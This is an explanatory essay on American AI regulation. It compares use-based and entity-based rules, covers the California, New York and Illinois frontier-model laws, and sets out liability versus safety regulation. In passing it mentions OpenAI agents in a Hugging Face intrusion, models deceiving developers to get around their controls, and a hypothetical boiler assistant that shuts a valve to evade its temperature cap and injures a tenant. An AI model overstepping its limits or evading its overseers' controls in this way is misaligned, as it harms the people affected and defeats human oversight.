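Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argued in 2024 that regulating uses of AI often reaches much further than regulating the technology, and gave the EU's AI Act as an example. A rule on uses may bind every business that uses AI, while a rule on models binds a handful of developers.

Ball disagreed at the time in Hyperdimensional's *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*, written on the day OpenAI released GPT-4o, which could hold a spoken conversation and guess a person's mood through a phone camera. The AI Act bans the use of AI to infer people's emotions at work or in schools, except for medical and safety reasons. A teacher can lawfully conclude from a pupil's face that the pupil is upset, but may break the law by asking ChatGPT. Ball thought this was absurd. He wanted rules on conduct, which forbid fraud or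 theft whatever tools someone uses, and he said that critics like Hammond were confusing these with rules on use. A commenter, apparently Hammond, replied that Ball's example showed how broad rules on use could be.

By 2025 Ball was making a similar point himself. He and Ramakrishnan discuss HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators seriously considered until March of that year. It would have required developers, distributors and business users of AI, except small businesses, to write risk plans and impact assessments for systems that could materially affect a consumer's access to jobs or to services such as banking and education. The bill defined the decisions it covered so broadly that it might have applied to a company that advertised a job on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the ad, or that used a chatbot to draft the job description. The company would also have had to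 answer technical questions about the system that experts struggle with.

This is a strong objection to HB 1709 but not to every rule on use. A law requiring a temperature cap before any AI system could control a building's hot water would fit on a page and wouldn't affect most businesses. Howard sensibly suggests similar rules that would make people disclose when they are connecting an AI system to sensitive infrastructure and, for some connections, require safety checks beforehand. But legislators would have to write such rules one danger at a time, often after the first accident.

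Ball's rules on conduct avoid that difficulty and are close to what Perault wants. Their weakness is that laws against fraud and hacking usually require intent, a gap that the Hugging Face intrusion exposed.

Legislators in the United States already regulate mostly things other than models. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) counts more than 1,200 state AI bills in 2025, of which almost 150 became law. *Regulating the Tool or the Trouble*, a survey of such bills by the International Center for Law & Economics, finds that most do not regulate how developers build AI systems. The argument over regulating models is therefore about a small group of laws aimed at the largest developers.

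### Three state laws for large developers

California, New York and Illinois have passed the main American laws of this type. All three apply to a "frontier model", meaning a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and place their main duties on frontier model developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only harm that occurs because the model helps to make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

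| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

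California's SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use only inside the company, and it protects employees who report dangers (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). New York's Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, although she thought the bill too vague. Amendments she signed in March 2026 brought it closer to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois went further by requiring an independent auditor to check each year whether a developer has complied (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The developer must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report.

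These laws use model size to decide whom they cover, but most of the duties concern how the company behaves. This brings them close to what Ball and Ramakrishnan call entity-based regulation, which targets the company as a whole. Ball and Ramakrishnan would drop the size test and cover any company that spends, for example, more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research. They point out that OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model released in 2024, was better at programming than many larger ones and almost certainly fell below the usual threshold. Dozens of small models working together might be as dangerous as one large model. California and New York address part of this problem by counting the computing power developers use to improve a model after its initial training. California's technology department must also recommend changes to the definitions every year.

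The three laws do little to regulate uses. A developer has to list a model's intended uses when it releases one, but integrators and deployers have no duties unless they also train frontier models, so the boiler's integrator would have none.

Much of the criticism of model regulation does not apply to these laws. They don't require anyone to get a model approved before publishing it, and a start-up below the revenue line avoids the heaviest duties, though it must still publish basic information and report serious incidents if it trains a frontier model. New York's rules come closest to a licence. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars a large developer from developing or operating a frontier model in the state unless it files a disclosure statement and pays its share of the regulator's costs. But the statement covers the company's names, addresses,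 owners and contacts, and the regulator does not use it to judge whether the model is safe.

The more serious criticism is that the laws require too little. Each company writes its own framework and can be fined for breaking it, which gives the company a reason to promise less. A $1 million penalty is also at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to owe one.

The reporting rules might not have covered the Hugging Face intrusion, the best-known agent incident of the year. In California and New York, a critical safety incident normally involves death, injury or a catastrophe. The one exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke the deception and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could argue that its agents had found flaws in its software and had not deceived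 anyone. But if the boiler assistant ran on a frontier model and shut a valve to get around its temperature cap, burning a single tenant might be enough to make the incident reportable. Both statutes count any "loss of control" of a frontier model that causes bodily injury, and neither defines loss of control.

An injured person cannot sue under any of these laws. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that each state's attorney general enforces them. But the California and New York statutes preserve existing claims, so the tenant could still sue for negligence and might use a developer's breach of its own framework as evidence. She could not get the developer's incident report through a public records request, because both states exempt those reports.

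New York's act adds that it does not stop a large developer from blaming another "person, entity, or factor". The clause does not create a new defence, but it leaves developers free to argue that the model's own behaviour was such a factor. In California, the 2025 statute on AI autonomy would probably rule out that argument.

### Lawsuits instead of rules

The Trump administration opposes state laws that regulate AI developers. Stanciuc reports that David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, shares Treasury Secretary Bessent's preference for existing liability law. But the administration has not relied entirely on lawsuits. On 9 October 2026, its Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents involving their models and repair any harm, and warned that it would not tolerate delay.

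One advantage of the administration's position is that juries judge harm that has already happened, whereas legislators have to predict it. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist and co-founder of the data and AI company Databricks, similarly argues in Fortune (2026) that to certify an agent before release, a regulator would have to foresee every tool it might use, including tools that do not exist yet. He wants companies to evaluate AI systems continuously while people are using them, much as society supervises drivers and doctors. His plan would still need rules in advance, but they would apply to an agent for as long as it is in use.

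The economist Steven Shavell argued in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that liability tends to work better when companies know more than regulators about their own risks. It also costs less to run, because the courts only get involved after an accident. Regulation tends to work better when a company could not pay for the harm it might cause, or when victims are unlikely to sue. Both sets of conditions apply to AI developers. They know far more about their risks than any regulator, but the worst accidents would bankrupt them, and some victims might never find out what had happened, as Anthropic's test incidents showed.

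Ramakrishnan thinks that liability undermines even the first advantage, because it discourages developers from studying dangers that a plaintiff could later say they knew about. Other industries have the same problem, but American regulators can order chemical companies to test their products and car makers to recall theirs, which gives those companies a reason to look for dangers. Frontier AI has no comparable regime. Replacing negligence with strict liability would not solve the problem, because a company that had to pay whether or not it was careful would lose even more money from evidence that its model causes harm.

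His other objection is about harm too large for a company to pay for. In one example, a developer worth $5 billion chooses among three safety programmes for a model that could cause a $200 billion catastrophe. The last two columns of this table follow from his figures.

| Programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Expected harm to everyone | Expected payment by the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
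| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million |

The comprehensive programme is best for the public. It costs $190 million more than the basic one and prevents $1.8 billion more in expected harm. But the developer can never lose more than the $5 billion it has. Under strict liability, its total expected cost is $60 million for the basic programme, $75 million for the advanced one and $205 million for the comprehensive one. A developer that cares only about money will choose the basic programme.

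Ramakrishnan argues that negligence does better, because a careful developer may owe nothing. In this example, negligence helps if a jury would accept the advanced programme as reasonable. The developer will then pay $50 million for that programme and avoid liability, which is cheaper than choosing the basic programme and risking bankruptcy. If the jury would accept only the comprehensive programme, the basic one is the cheaper choice despite that risk. Real companies have other reasons to avoid a catastrophe, including the consciences and careers of the people who run them. Even so, the example gives reason to doubt that any liability rule is enough on its own for harm on this scale.

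Liability might even make a company more reckless after an accident. A developer that expects a ruinous judgment in three years has little left to lose, so it may rush out a risky new model, hoping to earn enough to survive. Ramakrishnan finds this especially worrying because developers are already racing each other.

He considers several ways legislators could repair the incentives while still relying on lawsuits. A developer that lost a case could owe extra damages if it had not looked for the harm and disclosed it, or had not hired independent evaluators. After a catastrophe, its directors could be personally liable if they had skipped a precaution that a comparable company was taking. These ideas would help by making it expensive to remain ignorant, but he doubts they would be enough, because a developer would still expose itself to liability whenever it found evidence of harm.

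Ramakrishnan therefore wants the law to require developers to investigate and reduce their risks, and to let independent experts or officials check that they do. In 2024 he wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that detailed safety regulation might be premature and that legislators should build on tort law, but he now says that highly dangerous capabilities are emerging. He still wants tort law to compensate victims, but he and the administration disagree about whether it can also prevent the worst accidents.

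Of the three states' measures, the Illinois audits come closest to what he wants, but they have a weakness in that the developer hires the auditor. Ramakrishnan notes that former employees of the big AI companies founded many of the groups that now test models for dangerous abilities, and that these groups depend on the companies' goodwill for access. A legal duty to hire an auditor should reduce that dependence, but an auditor that wants to be rehired still has a reason to be lenient.
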